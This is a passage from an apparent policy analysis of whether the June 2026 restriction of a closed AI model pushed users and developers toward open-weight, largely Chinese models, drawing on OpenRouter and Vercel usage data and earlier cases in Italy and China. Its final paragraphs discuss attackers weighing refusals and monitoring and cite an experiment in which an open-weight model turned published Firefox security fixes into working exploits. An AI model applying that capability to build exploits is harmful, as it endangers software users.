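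Yuyuan Tantian also wrote that the new system would let regulators find and cut off technology transfers that endanger national security, and called this kind of management a national capability. So despite their different tones, Yuyuan Tantian and Thorbecke both expect open releases to continue for now. They also both think Beijing is acquiring the power to stop some of them, but they disagree about whether foreigners should mind.

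The releases since October support the first half of that view. DeepSeek and MiniMax published models within a week of the notice. In November, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which builds on K3, a model with well over two trillion parameters. These releases show that the registration duty did not stop Chinese companies from publishing models close to the frontier. They do not test the licensing system, which does not apply until the ministries finish the list.

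### If the main supplier can stop

People who make the displacement argument usually assume that open models will remain available, so anyone who loses a closed American model can download a Chinese one. If Beijing refused licences for new releases, users could still use every model already published, but those models would slowly fall behind.

The effect on misuse would be mixed. If new open releases stopped while closed models kept improving, hackers who switched from a closed model to an open one would lose more and more ability. For hacking, *r*, the harm users do after switching compared with before, would therefore fall, and restricting a closed model would be more likely to work. But a hacker with the old open model would be no weaker than before, and if a published model could already help someone make a biological weapon, stopping its successors would not reduce that risk.

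Many ordinary users would probably move to hosted Chinese models instead, because the draft does not restrict APIs. Those services can monitor customers and cut them off, so their users would be less hidden than people running models at home. But Chinese operators would do the monitoring, and an American restriction on a closed model would have sent its users to a service that the United States could neither supervise nor shut down.

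The draft is a more direct problem for countries and companies that chose open weights to avoid depending on Washington. CFG, a European think tank, had already warned that adopting Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Downloaded weights reduce this dependency because Beijing cannot take them back, so users have time to find a replacement, which Anthropic's customers did not have on June 12. But a country that has built its public services on Qwen or Kimi would still need someone to supply the next version.

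Just Security also argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. The October draft adds to that argument. If the United States discouraged its own open developers and China later stopped releases, most countries would have no recent open model to use. This is a good reason to want several countries to produce strong open models, but it does not show that any particular model is safe to publish.

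Both governments could instead restrict open models together, through the kind of global agreement that Lambert had thought was far off. By October the two countries had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's draft named self-modifying malicious software as a danger, one that American officials also fear. These steps are still far short of an agreement to hold back models above some level of danger. If there were such an agreement, people who lost a closed model would have few new open ones to move to, and the displacement argument would be much weaker. The concentration argument would be somewhat stronger, because two governments would then be deciding which models everyone else could have.

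## To December 2026: did users and developers move to open models?

The first two steps of the displacement argument are that users move to open-weight models and that developers release more of them. By December 2026, a good deal of data existed on both. Use of open-weight models had grown greatly, but it is hard to trace much of the growth to anything a government did.

### A fall that began before the order

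The most quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the combined share of OpenRouter use going to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and linked the drop to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI.

Nearly all of that fall came before the order on Fable 5. The three companies had 72% in June 2025, according to figures from the research firm Exponential View, cited by the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. By mid-April 2026, eight weeks before the order, Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put Google at about 13%, Anthropic at about 12% and OpenAI at about 10%. Their combined share of about 35% was only two points above the June 2026 figure. The compilers may count a little differently, but no plausible difference would move most of the decline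 to the second half of June.

Figures for open-weight models show the same pattern. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts their share of tokens at 31% in the week of December 1, 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. On June 2, ten days before the order, Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to a named open or closed model. If the two measures are comparable, about four-fifths of the year's rise had happened by June 2.

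The three companies could also have lost share without losing customers. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1 and 46.7 trillion in a typical week of late June. If its weekly volume was about the same in early January as in early December, use of the three companies' models grew about fivefold, from roughly 3 trillion tokens a week to 15 trillion, while use of other companies' models grew much faster.

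The web-hosting company Vercel publishes a monthly index covering a different group of customers, businesses whose finished products connect to AI models through its AI Gateway. The figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and, for DeepSeek in May, from Plushcap's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*.

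| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | DeepSeek's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 1% | about 61% |
| May | at least 17% | 17% | 65% |
| June | 29% | 22.6% | 61% |
| July | 36% | about 25% | 65% |

DeepSeek's largest jump came in May, after it introduced its V4 models and before the order. Growth continued after Fable 5 returned on July 1. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open weights had 28.4% of the gateway's tokens on June 24, during the shutdown, and 62% on August 22. A restriction could have a delayed effect, because companies take time to rebuild their products, but price and new models explain the pattern at least as well.

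### The weeks around June 12

Weekly figures should show a sudden move more clearly. National Business Daily adds up the tokens of the Chinese and American models on OpenRouter's leaderboard each week. Its article *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑* (宋, 2026) covers the week before the order, and *18.42万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (2026) and *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (2026) cover the next two weeks. The table's autumn figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). All amounts are in trillions of tokens.

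| Week | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–7 | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 |
| June 8–14 (order on June 12) | 44.6 | 18.42 | 5.72 |
| June 15–21 | 46.7 | 18.81 | 5.76 |
| June 22–28 | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 |
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 |

Use of the leading Chinese models, most of which have open weights, grew by about 30% in the week of the order but by only 2% in the first full week after it. Use of American models also barely changed in that first full week. Of the models 宋 describes, Claude Opus 4.8 had the fastest growth in use, at 36%. It was the obvious replacement for Fable 5, but it was only three weeks old, so its use might have grown anyway.

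In the last week of June, Chinese models rose 8% and American ones fell 26%, which looks more like displacement, but much of the change comes from counting only models on the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ranked just below a model with 1.69 trillion tokens, dropped off the leaderboard that week, and its absence could explain nearly all of the 1.51 trillion tokens that American models lost. GLM-5.2 joined with 2.11 trillion tokens, more than the whole Chinese increase.

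These figures don't disprove displacement, because Fable 5 was too new for its users to have a visible effect on them. In its first four days, it reached 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. If the ratio was similar on OpenRouter and the requests were about as long, Fable 5 would have used around 0.28 trillion tokens there in a full week. Even if all those tokens had moved to Chinese models, the Chinese total would have risen by only 1.5%. That total's weekly changes in June were all larger, ranging from 0.4 trillion to more than 4 trillion tokens.

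### Where Fable 5's customers went

Vercel's spending figures are a better indication. In June, when Fable 5 was available for only four days, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% to 61%. OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, while open-weight models stayed just under 4%. If customers moved money because of the order, most of it seems to have gone to OpenAI, another closed company. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic's share was also about 61% in April, when no restrictions were in place.

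When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes, "The work returned; the customers were different." The figure does not show that the earlier customers left. If 50 teams had tried Fable 5 in June, and all 50 came back in July along with 450 new ones, nine in ten would still be new. July was likely to bring many new teams because the model was on sale for a month instead of four days. To measure displacement, Vercel would have to follow the June teams and compare them with similar teams that had never used Fable 5.

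Despite what founders said in June about depending on one model, enough businesses were willing to depend on Fable 5 again that it soon accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway, second only to Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.2 is the model most likely to have gained from the order. It reached Vercel's gateway on June 16, four days after Fable 5 disappeared, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month, and its customer count grew much faster, which suggests that many teams were trying it out. But a strong new open-weight model could evidently attract customers quickly without a shutdown. Kimi K3 had a similar launch in July, when Fable 5 was available. Its daily volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, and it ranked eighth on the gateway by July 31, whereas GLM-5.2 had ranked eleventh in its second week.

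### What token counts measure

Price is the strongest rival explanation. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that OpenRouter attributes 28% of this fall to customers choosing cheaper open-weight models and 33% to caching, in which a provider stores text that a customer sends repeatedly and charges less to process it again.

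Agents made price matter more. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from an account that behaved like a person. Accounts that behaved like agents used 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In January they paid slightly more per token than the human-like accounts, but by November they paid less than a third as much, apparently because they were using the cheapest models.

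A company that uses a DeepSeek agent to sort invoices can use more tokens than hundreds of people using Claude, without giving up Claude. In early December, the most used model on OpenRouter was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much closer to a frontier model, had 5 trillion, about half as many as Claude Opus 5.5. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Vercel thinks DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing", because buyers first decide how good a model the task needs and then compare prices.

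OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. In late 2025 it handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to *State of AI*, by the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with a yearly contract. Its figures also leave out people who run models on their own machines. Their use is the hardest to control, whereas people who use open models through OpenRouter rely on a host that can keep logs.

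Hugging Face's Clément Delangue said in August that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). That figure covers only open models, so it shows which of them people prefer but cannot show whether anyone left a closed model. Ten of the twelve months also came before the June order. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times while another company downloads a model once and runs it for a year.

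### Italy in 2023 and China in 2024

Two earlier cases are easier to interpret in some ways. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of anything that happened in all the countries at once.

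Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. To see why, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries. Relative to that mix, Google searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose clearly in Italy, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They concluded that people quickly found ways around the block.

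The estimated fall of a half calls for some caution, because the same economists got a more mixed result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evidence that people circumvented the block is more useful here than either productivity estimate.

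Italy's block is good evidence about how people get around a restriction, but poor evidence about whether they switch to other models. ChatGPT was still running everywhere else, so Italians could use it by appearing to be abroad, and in April 2023 hardly any open-weight models were worth switching to. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had turned Fable 5 off worldwide, so disguising one's location achieved nothing, and GLM-5.2 was free to download. An order that blocked only foreigners, as Lutnick's letter required on paper, might have produced a result closer to Italy's.

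OpenAI's withdrawal from China is closer to a test of whether developers switch models when they lose access to one. OpenAI had never officially offered its service there, but many Chinese developers reached its API indirectly. In June 2024 it warned them that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting July 9. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) were offering free tokens and help switching to their models.

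Those offers show that rivals expected customers to switch, but not how many did. The warning applied to all of China at once, so there was no comparison group. Businesses could also still buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Many customers who switched probably went to a Chinese company's hosted service, outside the control of American officials.

### Did the restrictions lead to new releases?

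OpenRouter added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026. At that rate, some notable open-weight release will follow any government action within a week or two, so timing alone is almost no evidence that the action prompted the release. Better evidence would be a developer giving the restrictions as a reason, or changing a plan after them.

Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, is the most prominent new American open-weight model. The Rundown AI (2026) reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Amazon presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. In its first week, Ergo processed 2.51 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model new that week. Amazon says it wants to compete with China on price, and it also earns money by renting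 out the computers that run such models. Neither reason depends on the order against Anthropic, though Amazon may have noticed that customers were nervous.

Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. The French company has published weights since 2023, so the release continued an existing strategy. Reflection also made its plans before anyone lost access to Fable 5. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, eight months earlier, to build an open American rival to DeepSeek.

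Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 did seem to be a change of course. The apparent exemption of open models from the government's review gave Meta a reason to publish, but so did its long history with Llama, and having the incentive is not evidence that Meta acted on it.

The stated motive for national programmes is much clearer than their effect. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held five days after the order, found that people abroad had paid more attention to Washington's "kill switch" than to Fable 5's dangerous abilities. It found that this had strengthened the case for AI sovereignty, but that many national projects lacked clear funding and technical expertise.

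The largest European commitments predated the order. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* lists the InvestAI plan to mobilise €200 billion, which the European Commission announced in February 2025, along with 19 publicly supported computing centres and a consortium that is building multilingual models. It puts Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and notes that the EU has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing power. The order may have made such programmes easier to defend politically, but by December there was no clear example of a supply response, meaning a model that would not have existed without the order.

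Money is another reason for doubt. Open-weight models accounted for 36% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July but only 8.6% of the spending, though their share of spending had more than doubled since June. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because investment follows revenue. When users switch mainly because open models are cheap, the developers of those models earn little to fund the next one.

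### How far behind, and behind what

Most measures put open-weight models several months behind closed ones. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The larger gap is probably closer to what a customer would notice on unfamiliar work, because training on similar questions can raise a model's score on public tests.

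Other comparisons make the gap look small. Mozilla's report on open-source AI, as summarised in NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, scored K3 at 57 and Claude Opus 5 at 61 on one index. By December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the same testing company, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It had also roughly matched Mythos 5 on the UK institute's hacking tests.

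The gap between the best open and closed models matters little for simple work, such as copying a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet, an example given by Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View. It matters a lot for the hardest work, where a customer who loses the best closed model will usually prefer the second-best closed model to an open one. This is probably why OpenAI gained spending share in June and open-weight models did not. If a government restricted every closed model above the level of the best open ones, many more people might switch to open models.

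How long a restriction lasts should matter too. Fable 5 was gone for 18 days, and someone who needed its full ability could do better by waiting than by switching. If the government had kept it off the market for six months, open-weight models might have reached its level, in which case customers would have lost little by switching to one.

CFG gives another reason why companies stay with closed providers, which is that they sell security, legal compliance and support along with the model. A business that runs open weights has to build these itself or buy them from several suppliers, and European companies already struggle to hire engineers to do this work.

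### What is known of *d* and *s*

Nobody has measured *d*, the fraction of harmful use that moves elsewhere after a restriction. The platforms offer indirect evidence about ordinary customers. These customers changed models often in 2026, regardless of government action. In July, three in four of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. The order added too little switching to show up in the published totals, and the spending figures suggest that some customers who lost Fable 5 chose another closed model.

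Nobody can confidently attribute any release to the 2026 restrictions, so *s*, the harm from extra releases that a restriction causes, could be zero. It could also be modestly positive, since models take months to build and companies rarely publish all their reasons for releasing them. It could even be negative if the shutdown slowed a developer who was distilling Fable 5.

Neither platform's data can show much about malicious users, even in principle. If one token in 10,000 served a harmful purpose and all of those tokens moved from closed models to open ones, the open share would rise by 0.01 percentage points. People with something to hide would also avoid a marketplace that keeps records.

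Malicious users also have more reason than ordinary customers to move to open models. Ordinary customers compare price and quality, while attackers have to consider refusals, monitoring and the chance that a provider will close their account. Some attackers would need less persuading than others because an open model can already do their work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who could do that did not need Fable 5, so an order withdrawing it would not have changed the attacker's methods or the figures on OpenRouter.
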